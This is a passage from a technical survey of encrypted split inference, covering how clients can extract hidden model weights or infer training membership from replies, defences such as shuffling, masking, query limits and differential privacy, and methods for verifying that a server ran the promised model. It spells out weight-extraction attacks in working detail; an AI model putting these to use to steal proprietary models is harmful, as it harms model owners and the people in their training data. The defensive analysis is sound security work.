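| The largest 1% of weights | 47.9% | 74.8% | 68.8% |
| A random 20% of layers | 50.8% | 79.3% | 66.1% |
| The whole network | 10.7% | 15.4% | 10.9% |

In the scheme with random layers, the exposed weights are also multiplied by a secret number. None of the partial schemes protected the model nearly as well as hiding the whole network. On average across all twelve combinations of network and dataset, an attacker's copies were about four times as accurate under the partial schemes as when everything was hidden. The small number of queries exaggerates this gap, since an attacker with more queries could also make better copies of a fully hidden network.

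Hiding the last layer worked better than the other partial schemes in all three columns, but only because the enclave returned labels instead of scores. In split inference, the client receives the scores, so it can solve for the weights of a single linear layer.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a share of the network that would be safe to expose, but found no single share that worked for every dataset. Starting from the last layer and working backwards, they hid more of AlexNet until stealing the model was no easier than when all of it was hidden. They had to hide the whole network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but for two other image datasets it was enough to hide layers that accounted for 39% of the computation.

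"No Privacy Left Outside" traces the problem to training the model before dividing it. The owner usually starts from a public pretrained model and trains all of it on private data, so every layer, including those the owner later exposes, contains something learned from that data. The paper's alternative, TEESlice, keeps the public model unchanged and trains small additional layers, called slices, on the private data. The enclave hides only the slices. Attackers' copies of these networks were on average 1.23 times as accurate as copies made when the whole network was hidden, and the protected networks were as accurate as ordinary ones.

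The slices in *TEESlice* (2024) connect to the public model at several depths, so data passes back and forth between them. With encryption, each return to the client would add a round trip and reveal more intermediate values to the client. A simpler version gives the client an unchanged public model, which discloses nothing new, and trains only the server part, as Li, He and colleagues did. This may lower accuracy, as it did in their one-block version.

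The client can also copy the server's layers more easily if they began as public weights and changed only slightly in training, because the client can start from the same weights and has little left to find. The owner should therefore hide the layers that private data changed most, and keep enough of them together on the server to include several non-linear steps. The last linear layer alone is the worst choice, even if it is the only layer trained on private data.

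### Leaks through the encrypted reply

So far, the client has used only the scores. But the encrypted reply is far larger than the scores, and the client can use its secret key to examine the rest.

Unused slots can contain partial sums from the computation. Suppose the server computes a weighted sum by multiplying, rotating and adding. The first slot then holds the full sum. If the ciphertext has enough zeros after the activation, the second slot holds the sum without the first product, the third holds it without the first two, and so on. The client can subtract neighbouring slots to get each product, then divide by its own activation to get the weights. A single query would reveal every weight used in that sum. To prevent this, the server can multiply the unwanted slots by zero, which may use another level, or choose a packing that puts the same sum in every slot.

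The encryption errors can leak weights too. In the earlier example with two slots, the client encrypted 3 and 5 as 3,002 and 5,001, and the server multiplied them by 200 and 400. Before the server divides by 1,000, the sum is 2,600,800, when exact inputs would have given 2,600,000. The extra 800 is 200 × 2 + 400 × 1, the client's own errors multiplied by the server's weights. If the server returned this number, the client could look for two whole numbers a and b with

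3,002a + 5,001b = 2,600,800.

If both weights are below 1,000, only 200 and 400 fit. The client therefore learns both weights from one reply, although the intended answer, 2.6, isn't enough to determine either. Rescaling by dividing and rounding removes most of this information in the example, but it isn't designed or guaranteed to hide weights.

The standard remedy is noise flooding. Before replying, the server adds a fresh encryption of zero and random noise much larger than any error that depends on its weights. If the noise is 2^40 times as large as that error, the client has only about a one in 2^40 chance of telling two sets of weights apart by the errors in one reply. The modulus needs about 40 more bits so that the client can still recover the scores. Hall and colleagues don't mention noise flooding, but in their experiments it would bring the moduli to 128 and 180 bits, which still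 fit N = 8,192. Flooding would not stop the 33-query attack, which needs only the scores.

### What the answers reveal about the training data

A client may care less about the weights than about the people whose records were used to train the model. In a membership inference attack, the client tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained the network only on patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

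The attack works because networks tend to give higher-confidence scores to examples they were trained on. The client trains its own imitation networks on similar data, so it knows which records were used to train each one. It then trains a classifier to distinguish those records from others using the imitation networks' scores, and applies the classifier to the real network's scores.

Exposing weights makes it easier to tell whether a record was in the training data. Zhang and colleagues used test sets in which half the records came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their attack was right 69% of the time on average with the whole network exposed and 64% with only the last layer hidden. With everything hidden and only labels returned, they put the figure at 50%. In encrypted split inference the client receives scores, so it could do better than 50% even if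 it holds no layers. Pereteanu and colleagues measured only 52% to 60% on their split system, depending on how much the attacker knew.

A client that copies the server part gains full access to the model, which puts more than membership at risk. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov cite work in which attackers with such access reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition network and extracted credit card numbers from a language model. The client can also use the copy to search for inputs that fool the original, such as spam that passes a filter.

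### Why the share of weights is a poor measure of secrecy

A limit on the share of weights given away, such as the 0.3% cap in the VGG16 experiment, is easy to calculate but doesn't measure any of these risks. If the server keeps both fully connected layers of OpenMined's digit network, it withholds 64% of the 26,010 weights (including constants), but about 3,100 queries are still enough to make an exact copy.

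A small share of the weights can also be valuable. When the server held eight of VGG-11's eleven layers, the client held three convolutional layers, which contain about 4% of the convolutional weights in the standard design. A copy made from 1,000 images reached 70% accuracy with those layers and 50% without them. But if the client's part is an unchanged public model, the owner could hand over 99% of the weights without disclosing anything new.

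A better measure is the quality of the best copy a client could make. The owner can estimate this by training a replacement for the server part, using the client part, a realistic amount of data and as many queries as the service allows. The owner should then repeat this with public models in place of the client part. The difference in accuracy and fidelity between the two copies shows how much the split reveals. The owner has to do this for each network, task and split point, since Zhang and colleagues found that results from one dataset didn't predict those from another.

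## Keeping more of the model secret

An owner can always keep more of the model secret by moving the split towards the input, but this makes every query slower. Alternatively, the owner can change which layers the client holds, what the client sees during the computation, or how many answers it gets.

### Hiding both ends of the network

In Split HE, Pereteanu and colleagues cut the network in two places. The server keeps the first layer and the last few, and the client receives the middle layers. Each inference then takes two round trips.

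1. The client encrypts its image and uploads it (1.7 MB).
2. The server applies the first convolution and returns the encrypted result (2.6 MB).
3. The client decrypts the result, runs the 12 to 15 middle layers in the clear, encrypts the activation and uploads it (0.1 to 1.1 MB).
4. The server runs the last one to four layers and returns the encrypted scores.

Pereteanu and colleagues trained a network with 700,000 weights to imitate one with 15.3 million. The smaller network reached 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.2% for the larger one.

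They then tried to copy the model, assuming an attacker who holds the middle layers and up to a tenth of the 50,000 training images. The attacker trains a replacement for the first layer to reproduce the server's replies, and a replacement for the last layers to produce the known answers. The table lists their timings and the fidelity of the copies.

| Encrypted final layers | Time per image | Copy from 500 images | Copy from 2,500 images | Copy from 5,000 images |
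|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 s | 50.8% | 56.4% | 59.4% |
| 2 | 4.77 s | 48.6% | 54.2% | 57.6% |
| 3 | 11.26 s | 43.2% | 50.8% | 53.0% |
| 4 | 28.56 s | 38.1% | 41.1% | 42.2% |

Hiding four final layers instead of one makes inference 25 times slower and lowers the best copy's fidelity from 59% to 42.2%. Pereteanu and colleagues call 59% the worst case, but it is only the best result of one weak attack. In the split-training study described earlier, Li, Rakin and colleagues trained a complete network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, without using any part of the target, and it was 49.6% accurate. The attack on Split HE that reached 42.2% used five times as many images and had most of the target's layers. The networks and measures differ, but the attacker would probably have made a better copy without using those layers.

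Simple algebra does far better than 59% when each hidden end is a single linear layer. The client sees the first layer's output unencrypted. If that layer uses 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, each output channel depends on 27 weights and a constant, and one 32 × 32 image gives 1,024 equations for these 28 unknowns, so a semi-honest client can work out the whole first layer from one ordinary photograph. Recovering a single linear layer at the other end takes one more query than the layer has inputs. With 512 inputs, the 513 queries would take about eight minutes of the server's time, and the client would then have an exact copy of the model.

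Hiding the first layer protects almost nothing, although it accounts for at least four-fifths of the traffic and adds a round trip. Hiding more layers at the end helps, as long as non-linear steps separate them.

Pereteanu and colleagues also argue that Split HE resists copying better than the two-part design of Hall and colleagues. Using 1% of the training images, they copied a model split Hall and colleagues' way with 98% fidelity (95% elsewhere in the same paper) and one split their own way with 38% to 51%. But the comparison doesn't show which split is safer, because they tested Hall and colleagues' design on handwritten digits and their own on CIFAR-10, which is much harder to learn from a few hundred images.

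Their membership inference tests are somewhat more reassuring. An attacker with 10% of the training data and three imitation networks identified members with 52.3% precision, where guessing would give 50%. With 20% of the data and 20 imitation networks, the attack was right 59.6% of the time. On a digit network, the attacks scored 0.51 overall, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. But attacks with imitation networks normally use only the model's output scores, so these results give little evidence of how much the exposed middle layers help an attacker. Pereteanu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol has no formal privacy guarantee.

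### Giving the client a public network

The client part reveals nothing new if it is already public. The owner can take a published network, leave its early layers unchanged, and train only the layers that stay on the server. Brutzkus and colleagues did this with AlexNet in 2018, and *Pacifo* did it with ResNet-20. The client can then hold most of the network, which makes inference fast, and the owner's private data affects only the server part.

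This arrangement can reduce accuracy, as it did in *Pacifo*'s one-block version. The loss should be small when the public network was trained on data similar to the task's, and larger for images such as tissue slides, which look very different from ordinary photographs.

The answers still reveal the server's part of the network. If that part is a single linear layer on top of a public network, the client can solve for it exactly and then has everything the owner trained. A client with its own labelled examples may not need to query the server at all, since it can train a new final layer on the same public network. The owner can mainly protect the value of its training data here, so the arrangement works best when that data is hard to obtain and the server's part has several non-linear steps.

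With language models, the private part is often an adapter, a small set of trained weights that corrects the output of a public layer. If the public layer turns an activation h into Wh, the adapter adds B(Ah), where A and B are two narrow matrices. If the client runs the public layers and the server computes the corrections on ciphertexts, the client has to decrypt each correction before it can continue. Each correction consists of weighted sums of numbers the client already knows, so every token in a prompt gives it another set of equations for the weights. If h has 4,096 numbers, then 4,096 tokens with linearly independent activations determine the product BA, which is enough to copy the adapter. That takes about 114 prompts of 36 tokens. A private adapter inside a public model is therefore much easier to copy than a private block of layers at the end.

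### Shuffling the intermediate values

The client doesn't have to hold any weights. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025) describes Safhire, a system in which the server computes every linear layer on ciphertexts and sends each result back to the client for the exact ReLU.

To keep the client from solving for the weights, the server puts the outputs of every layer except the last in a secret random order before returning them. The client can still apply ReLU because it acts on each number separately, and the server restores the original order before computing the next layer.

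Biswas and colleagues compared Safhire with Orion, which runs the whole network on ciphertexts. The table shows the time per image on one processor thread with a 10 Mbps connection, followed by accuracy. The number of bits is the precision of the intermediate sums.

| Network and images | Orion | Safhire, 12 bits | Safhire, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 867 s, 91.7% | 131 s, 89.6% | 189 s, 90.0% |
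| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 1,254 s, 57.0% | 521 s, 53.2% | 739 s, 53.2% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 10,820 s, not measured | 3,739 s, 49.5% | 5,298 s, 70.2% |

The largest speedup reported for Safhire, 7.6-fold, comes from an 8-bit version of ResNet-20 for which the paper gives no accuracy. At the precisions with known accuracy, Safhire is 1.7 to 6.6 times faster than Orion. This speed requires the client to stay online for one exchange per linear layer, and the traffic reaches 170 MB for ResNet-20 and 499 MB for ResNet-18.

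If the server kept the same shuffled order for each layer across many queries, a client could work out every layer in its shuffled form and combine them into an exact working copy of the model. This works because reordering a hidden layer's neurons, together with the matching weights in the next layer, doesn't change the model's answers. Biswas and colleagues argue that a client can't reconstruct the model because it can't guess which of 512! possible orders a layer's 512 outputs are in, but the client doesn't need the original order to make a working copy.

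The protection therefore depends on using a new order for every query. In Safhire, the server derives the order from a session identifier that is meant to be unique to each request. The client generates this identifier, so the server must reject any it has already received.

*Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) exploits a leak that remains even when the server shuffles its outputs into a new order each time. In the attack, the client sends a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, so the reply contains one column of the layer's weights (plus any constants the layer adds), in random order and with a little encryption noise. Suppose the column is (3, −1, 2) and the client decrypts 2.3, 2.8 and −1.2. The noise must stay below half a rounding step, or honest clients would get wrong answers, so the client can round the numbers to 2, 3 and −1 and sort them. It then knows exactly which values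 the column contains, but not which output each belongs to.

For a layer with d inputs, this takes d + 1 queries. In tests on real ciphertexts, Kim and Lee recovered the sorted columns of all 21 convolutional layers of a ResNet-20 without error, using 5,712 queries. If the server also reorders a layer's inputs with every query, the client can't choose which column each query targets, and the widest layer takes about 5,400 queries instead of 577.

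Sorted columns identify the model, although they are not a working copy of it. Kim and Lee used them to tell 20 separately trained networks apart and to match 15 fine-tuned networks to their parents, and made no mistakes in either task. A client could use the sorted columns to find out which public network the owner started from, then start its own copy from the same one.

Kim and Lee also say that the leak helps a client train a copy. In one test, the leaked figures raised a copy's accuracy from 71.6% to 74.7%. But the corresponding figures from an unrelated network raised it to 74.0%, so most of the gain came from general properties of trained networks. The attack mainly exposes the model's identity and ancestry.

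Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem. When Kim and Lee raised the noise to 100 times the rounding margin, the network's accuracy stayed at 82.2% and they still identified all 20 models. At 1,000 times the margin, they identified only one of the 20, but accuracy fell to 59%. A client can also reduce the noise by repeating each query and averaging the replies. At the higher noise level, five repetitions cut the average error from 0.92 to 0.38.

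The two groups also disagree about differential privacy. Biswas and colleagues show that shuffling strengthens a differential privacy guarantee if the noise already provides one for each output. Kim and Lee object that the noise can't provide one, because noise smaller than half a rounding step never makes two different outputs look alike. They add that the guarantee limits what a reply can reveal about the input to a fixed model, whereas the owner needs a limit on what replies reveal about the model. Both objections are sound. Biswas and colleagues partly concede the first, since they state their theorem conditionally and say that enforcing the condition would make the client's results less accurate.

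### Masking the intermediate values

Masking hides the intermediate values. In Delphi, a system that combines homomorphic encryption with other cryptographic methods, the server subtracts a random number r from each result y of a linear layer. The client receives y − r, which looks random, and the server keeps r. They then compute the ReLU using a garbled circuit, a scrambled version of the calculation that they can evaluate without revealing their inputs to each other. The client receives the result under a new mask and passes it to the next layer.

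A semi-honest client learns only the final answer and the shapes of the layers, but a dishonest client can also change the hidden values. If it adds 5 to its masked number, the hidden value also goes up by 5, and the server can't tell. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues) points out that most private inference protocols assume clients won't do this, and shows that a client who does can reconstruct all of the model's weights. According to a comparison in *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022), this takes about one query for every ten weights in a ten-class network when the service returns scores.

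Chen and Fan's own attack works even if the service returns only the predicted class. The client first finds an input on the border between two classes, where a small change is enough to change the prediction. Suppose a hidden value at this point is −3. ReLU turns it into zero, so the client can add 1 or 2 to it without effect. Once the client adds more than 3, the ReLU's output becomes positive and the prediction changes, which reveals that the value was −3. For a positive value, the client subtracts a growing amount before the ReLU and adds the same amount back afterwards, until the two no longer cancel. With enough of these values, it can solve for the weights one layer at a time, so errors don't build up with depth.

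On ResNet-18, the attack needed fewer than 50 queries per weight and had an average error below 0.03%. Kim and Lee put the total at about 500 million queries, which would take about 16 years at one second each. Slow inference therefore protects a network of this size for now. The attack on services that return scores needs hundreds of times fewer queries.

Protocols can stop a client from altering its masked numbers by attaching a check to each one. Muse does this, but according to *SIMC 2.0* (2022), it needs at least 15 times as much computation and communication as Delphi. Chandran, Gupta and colleagues developed a successor, SIMC, to reduce both. For an owner who expects dishonest clients, these protocols are the appropriate baseline for other designs, rather than Delphi.

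### Spreading the model over several servers

Chen and Khisti (2024), in *SECO*, divide the model among three servers. A gateway server, which belongs to the model's owner, holds the first layers and works with the client as in Delphi. Two remote servers hold the rest. For each remote layer with weights F, one server holds a random-looking matrix F₂ and the other holds F₃, where

F₂ + F₃ = F.

Neither matrix on its own reveals anything about F. Once the gateway's layers are finished, the client can wait while the servers complete the computation on masked values. The client learns the shapes of the gateway's layers, but not the number or design of the remaining ones. Split HE and Delphi can't hide this information, which may be valuable in itself.

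The client also has less to do. On ResNet-32 with two layers at the gateway, Chen and Khisti's client was busy for about a tenth as long as with Delphi, exchanged up to 18.5 times less data, and had a total wait 2.6 times shorter. The servers do the extra work, and for one small network they exchanged 50 MB per inference, compared with 1.1 MB in Falcon, a three-server system that assumes the servers don't collude.

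Chen and Khisti design the protocol to withstand an attacker who controls any two of the three servers. This holds for the client's data, but not for the whole model. If the two remote servers collude, they can add F₂ and F₃ to obtain all the remote layers. An owner who rents both servers from the same company would in effect give that company most of the model. The protocol also assumes that everyone follows the rules and that no server colludes with the client, and its gateway part has the same weakness to altered masks as Delphi. SECO therefore suits an owner who wants to hide a model's design from clients and can trust two independent hosts not to share their halves with each other.

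### Limiting and coarsening the answers

All of these arrangements give the client answers, and the client can learn about the model from them. Biswas and colleagues note that designers of private inference systems generally treat copying a model from its final outputs as outside their scope. The owner has to deal with such copying separately.

The server can limit the number of queries, but how well this works depends on what it hides. A client can recover a single linear layer with 32 inputs from 33 queries, so no useful limit protects that layer. A limit of a few thousand would be just low enough to stop the known attack that needs the fewest queries against two linear layers with a squaring step between them. It would also stop attacks that need millions of queries, including those in which a client with no images of its own copies a larger server part. No limit helps against a client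 that trains replacement layers on its own data without contacting the server.

The query limit has to count inputs, not requests. In systems that pack inputs as CryptoNets does, each slot belongs to a different image, and the server can't see how many slots are in use. With 4,096 slots, a single request could hold all 3,126 queries needed to recover the last layers of Hall and colleagues' digit network. The owner should count every request as if all its slots were full, or use a packing that fits only one input.

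Clients can also pool their answers or open several accounts. The time it takes to upload each set of keys is a weak deterrent, because the keys may be only a few megabytes when the server's part of the network is small.

Returning less information per answer is harder under encryption than on an ordinary service, because a CKKS server can't compare the scores to find the winning class. Protocols with masks allow this comparison because the two sides can compute it jointly. Returning only labels makes a dishonest client's work much slower but doesn't stop it, as Chen and Fan's attack shows. The server can easily add noise to encrypted scores, but the client can average it away. With ten times as much noise, the client needs a hundred times as many queries for the same precision, so noise is most useful with a strict query limit.

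Differentially private training protects the training data instead of the weights. Pereteanu and colleagues recommend this method for Split HE. During training, the owner limits how far any single record can move the weights and adds random noise to each update. This gives a formal bound on what the model reveals about any one record. The bound still holds if the client copies the entire model, which makes this the most dependable protection in this section for the people in the data. The method does not prevent copying, and the noise usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

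### Detecting extraction without reading the queries

A provider that can read its queries can look for signs of extraction, such as activations that no x-ray would produce, or thousands of inputs that each differ slightly from the last. Encryption hides these patterns along with the patient's data. The provider can still see who sends a request, when, and how large it is. It could run a test for suspicious activations on the ciphertext, but the result would be encrypted under the client's key, so the provider couldn't read it. Monitoring for harmful use faces the same obstacle.

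Kim and Lee mention a partial remedy that none of the shuffling and masking schemes they examined uses. The client could attach a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement about the hidden data is true without revealing anything else. In split inference, the statement might be that the ciphertext contains the client part's output for some image with pixel values in the normal range. This would stop the client from submitting arbitrary activations, and so block the easiest attacks on a server part with several layers. The client would have to do extra work for every query, because the proof must cover both the client's layers and the encryption.

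Such a proof can't show why the client wants the answer. A client needs only ordinary images to solve for a single linear layer or to perform distillation, in which it trains its own network to reproduce the scores it receives. These queries can look exactly like normal use even to a provider that reads them, and encryption also prevents the provider from checking whether the images come from real patients or a public collection.

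The owner therefore has to choose the server part and the query limit assuming that a client will use every query it is allowed for copying. A clinic that classifies 50 images a day sends 3,126 queries in about nine weeks. A client that sent the digit network 50 specially chosen activations a day would have an exact copy of the network's last layers in the same time, and the server's log would look the same for both clients.

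## Checking that the server ran the promised model

Encryption keeps the client's data private from the server, but it also prevents the client from seeing what the server computed. The client sends a ciphertext and receives another, which can decrypt to a plausible list of scores even if the server never ran the promised model. For example, the server could multiply the ciphertext by zero, add ten numbers of its choice and return the result.

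### What can go wrong

The obvious motive for cheating is money. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly swaps in another model to cut costs. *VeriLLM* (2025) lists changes that are harder to notice: lower numerical precision, pruned or distilled weights, and prompts that the provider has edited for commercial purposes. Encryption strengthens the motive because each layer takes so long to run. In Split HE, a server that trained one layer to imitate its last four would cut the time per image by about 96%, and the client might see only slightly worse answers.

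The weights can also be wrong without the owner cheating. An operator may load last year's version, or an intruder may have altered the file. Even correct weights give wrong results if the software has a bug, or if a number in the server's part of the network falls outside the range where the polynomials work.

A wrong result can also reveal the client's private data. Suppose a dishonest server multiplies an encrypted number by a factor chosen so that the product wraps around the modulus only if the number was large. The client then decrypts nonsense for some patients and normal scores for others. If the client repeats the query whenever it gets nonsense, the server learns whether each patient's number was large by seeing whether a repeat arrives.

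### What a credential proves

Hall and colleagues rely on a credential, a statement about the model's owner that an authority signs and the owner presents to the client before the first query. They suggest storing the model in a similar form so that the client can check that the model is the one it wanted.

The client then knows that somebody it trusts has vouched for the owner, but not whether the server loaded the model in question, whether anyone has changed the weights since, or whether the scores came from the ciphertext it sent. Hall and colleagues concede that this "isn't fine-grained trust" and propose schemes to track a model's performance, which might eventually expose a bad model but can't verify any single reply.

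### Checking a multiplication without trusting it

Most of a network's work consists of multiplying a matrix of weights by an activation. Freivalds' check, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, tests such a product with random numbers. Take a weight matrix W with the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and the activation h = (5, 6). The correct answer is

y = Wh = (2 × 5 + 1 × 6, 3 × 5 + 4 × 6) = (16, 39).

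The client picks a random pair r, say (7, 2), and keeps it secret until the server has answered. It multiplies the first row of W by 7 and the second by 2, and adds them:

rᵀW = (7 × 2 + 2 × 3, 7 × 1 + 2 × 4) = (20, 15).

It then compares two numbers:

(rᵀW)h = 20 × 5 + 15 × 6 = 190

r·y = 7 × 16 + 2 × 39 = 190.

They agree. If the server had returned (16, 40), the second number would have been 192, and the client would have rejected the answer. The wrong answer (18, 32) would pass, because 7 × 18 + 2 × 32 is also 190, but the server could find it deliberately only if it knew r. If the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime q, and the client draws r at random from the numbers below q, a wrong answer passes with probability at most 1/q.

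The check saves the client no work in this example, because computing rᵀW takes four multiplications, as many as computing Wh. It does save work when the client has many activations for the same matrix, because the client can compute rᵀW once and use it for all of them. With a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and 1,000 activations, checking takes about 670 times fewer multiplications than computing the products. But a language model produces its reply one token at a time, and each new activation depends on the previous token.

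*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) lets the client check a single product with little computation. It first gives r only a few non-zero entries, so the client combines only a few rows of W. This step alone is unsafe, because if the server falsifies one number out of 4,096 and the client looks at 31 of them, the client will almost certainly miss the error.

They therefore add an error-correcting code, a public matrix G that stretches the answer y to eight times its length. The code spreads errors out. If two answers differ in even one number, their stretched versions should differ in at least half of all positions. The client checks

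(eᵀQ)h = eᵀ(Gᵀy), where Q = GᵀW

and e is a random list with 31 non-zero entries. The chance that all 31 miss the error is at most 1 in 2^31, or about one in two billion. There is a similar chance that the errors cancel out. Merbaum and colleagues run the check twice with fresh random numbers, so a false answer survives with a probability below one in 10^18, however much computing power the server has.

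The matrix Q doesn't depend on the input, so anyone can compute it in advance and anyone else can check it by recomputing it. For a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix, this preparation took 124 seconds according to the paper's text and 149 seconds according to its table of preparation times. The table below gives the times per query, in milliseconds on a single processor thread.

| Size of square matrix | Multiplying | Checking | Hiding the input |
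|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 4,096 | 8.24 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 16,384 | 135.12 | 3.95 | 3.31 |

The client gains nothing when the matrices are small, which rules the method out for something like the digit network. For large matrices, the drawback is storage, because Q has eight times as many entries as W. Merbaum and colleagues call the space Q takes up on the client a key bottleneck.

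### Two modes for language models

Maverick, the system Merbaum and colleagues built on this check, runs in two modes. In the verification-only mode, the server reads the prompt, runs the whole model and streams the result of every matrix multiplication to the client. The client checks the multiplications and recomputes the less demanding steps between them, such as the activation functions. Its results must match the server's to the last bit even though the two use different hardware, so these steps use only operations that every standard processor rounds identically.

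They tested a laptop without a graphics card and a desktop with a 16 GB card. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, both machines generated tokens 81 to 270 times faster than they could by running the model themselves. On Llama 4, with 400 billion parameters, the laptop generated 7 to 15 tokens per second and the desktop 24 to 33. These speeds depend on the test connection, which ran at one gigabit per second. A client without a graphics card receives 13.8 MB for every token from Qwen3, so each token would take more than two seconds over a 50-megabit home connection.

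In the privacy mode, the client adds a mask x′ to each activation h before sending it, and later subtracts Wx′ from the reply. Computing Wx′ would normally take as much work as computing Wh. Merbaum and colleagues build each mask by combining a few columns of another public code, so the client can compute Wx′ by combining a few columns of a table prepared in advance. The mask's secrecy depends on a standard assumption, related to the one behind CKKS, that such combinations look random.

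The server can't continue to the next layer with masked numbers, so every multiplication requires a round trip. Qwen3 needs 257 round trips per token, which adds 2.6 seconds of waiting if each takes 10 milliseconds. Merbaum and colleagues therefore recommend this mode for links inside a data centre, where a trusted chip sends work to untrusted ones. In that setting, on a 72-billion-parameter model, Maverick generated tokens 10 to 12 times faster than MOSAIC, a comparable system that hides the weights from the server but doesn't verify the server's results. The comparison includes the time spent preparing masks for MOSAIC but not for Maverick.

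### Two servers and less storage

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) reduces the client's storage by using two servers. The protocol tolerates cheating by either server but assumes that the two do not collude. Neither server learns anything about the client's query, and the client checks the result against information that the model's owner publishes with the weights. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the client stores 179 MB instead of the 140 GB it would need to run the model. The protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, an earlier two-party system without verification, and the servers do no work beyond ordinary inference.

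The drawback is that the client must take more on trust. According to Merbaum and colleagues, whoever prepares the published information must not collude with the server that does the computing, whereas anyone can recompute Maverick's tables. That requirement seems acceptable if the model's owner prepares the information and an unrelated company runs the servers, but it offers little assurance if one company does both.

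### Why these checks need public weights

Both systems are for models whose weights anyone can download. Maverick requires this because its client needs Q, and anyone who has Q and the public code G can solve for W. Even without Q, the client has the input and output of each matrix multiplication, so it can calculate the weights after enough linearly independent activations. Safhire's client could do the same if the server didn't shuffle. Gupta and colleagues also delegate matrix multiplications one at a time, so their client could presumably recover hidden weights in the same way.

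The client thus gets this assurance, but the owner loses model secrecy. An owner who can accept that loss does not need encrypted split inference, because masks protect the client's data with much less computation.

### Hiding test questions among the real ones

A client can check a server without seeing any weights if it knows the right answers to some questions. In an ordinary cloud service, the provider may recognise the test questions and run the proper model only for those. Encryption removes this option because all ciphertexts look alike. If a server cheats on a share p of its queries and the client mixes in k test inputs, the client catches it with probability

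1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the server cheats on 10% of queries, 30 test inputs give a 96% chance of catching it. But the client needs reference answers from someone it trusts who has run the promised model.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built into each query. The client inserts three extra tokens, called sentinels, at random places in its prompt, and adjusts the encrypted instructions so that the sentinels and the real tokens don't influence each other. The server returns scores for every position, and the client compares the sentinels' scores with a list that a trusted party computed in advance from the real model.

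The comparison is sensitive. Pal and colleagues added up the differences between the returned and expected scores for several small Llama and Qwen models. The table shows the largest total they saw from an honest server and the smallest from each kind of substitution.

| What the server ran | Total difference |
|---|---|
| The right model, with ordinary rounding differences | up to 10.9 |
| The model after a single further training step | at least 471 |
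| The model with slightly simplified weight matrices | at least 833 |
| The model in 8-bit precision | at least 3,499 |
| Another model from the same family | at least 329,096 |

They recommend rejecting anything above 15 to 20. CKKS would need a looser limit because its own errors and polynomial approximations also shift the scores, and a subtle change such as one training step might then go undetected.

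The larger weakness is that the sentinels check only the computation at their own positions. With a 100-token prompt, a server that runs the right model on only three randomly chosen positions has about a 1 in 177,000 chance of picking the sentinels. But a server that tampers with one position escapes detection 97% of the time. A server can tamper with a single position whenever it knows which encrypted numbers belong to which position. Pal and colleagues raise this problem for protocols that divide the computation among several parties. It seems to affect CKKS too, since the server has to know how the client packed the slots, although skipping a few slots would save almost no computation.

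The proposed remedy is to mark the real tokens as well. The client adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to the prompt's embeddings, and a small trained network tries to identify the pattern from the model's last activation at each position. A server that skipped a position would have to guess, and would be right 1% of the time. When the server is honest, the small network identifies the pattern correctly about 99% of the time at each position. But the client accepts only if every position matches, so if the errors were independent, it would reject an honest reply to a 128-token prompt 72% of the time. Accepting a few mismatches would fix this but would let a dishonest server tamper with a few positions.

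Pal and colleagues assume public weights, though the sentinel test needs only reference scores. The owner of a private model would have to give each client its own short list of these scores, because a long list could expose the final layer to the attack of Carlini, Paleka and colleagues. For one of the models here, that attack would need only slightly more than 2,048 complete sets of scores. The reference list in the experiments contained 150,000, one for each token in 50,000 three-token sequences. The version of the test with noise patterns also requires the client to hold the final layer.

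### Proving a computation with secret weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a user check a reply without reference answers or public weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that it can't later match to different weights. With each reply, it then sends a proof that it knows weights that have this fingerprint and turn the given input into the given output.

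Many current systems base the proof on an idea also found in Maverick. The provider records every intermediate number of the computation and extends the record with an error-correcting code, so that a false step anywhere affects many positions. It then commits to the encoded record with hashes, so it can't change the record later. Another hash, whose output the provider can't control, selects a few positions to reveal, and the verifier checks whether the values there satisfy the equations that connect one layer to the next. Additions and multiplications translate directly into equations. For functions such as softmax, *NanoZK* (2026) uses tables of precomputed values, and the provider proves that each result appears in the table.

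Revealed positions would leak the weights over time, so the provider adds random masks to them. *Sable* (2026), a proof system for open models, omits the masks and estimates that without them, closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) made proofs practical for whole replies from small language models. It certifies the finished sequence instead of proving each token as the model generates it. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, works on the far larger 400-billion-parameter Llama 4. The prover's work depends on the 17 billion parameters the model uses for each token.

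| System and model | Tokens proved per second | Time to check a proof |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, GPT-2 | 2.9 | 1 to 3.7 s |
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 | 1.4 | 1 to 3.7 s |
| DeepProve, spread over several machines | up to 31 | not given |
| FlashProve, one request at a time | 17.4 | 17 to 21 s |
| FlashProve, 24 requests together | 111 | 17 to 21 s each |

The single-request rate, from Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, corresponds to 58.8 seconds for a request of 1,024 tokens, the longest FlashProve accepts. Merbaum and colleagues cite the same 58.8 seconds as the time to prove one new token after a 1,024-token prompt. That makes FlashProve look slower than it is, because it works on finished requests and can prove all the tokens of a reply in one pass. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof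 of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs nine seconds for the same number at its best rate.

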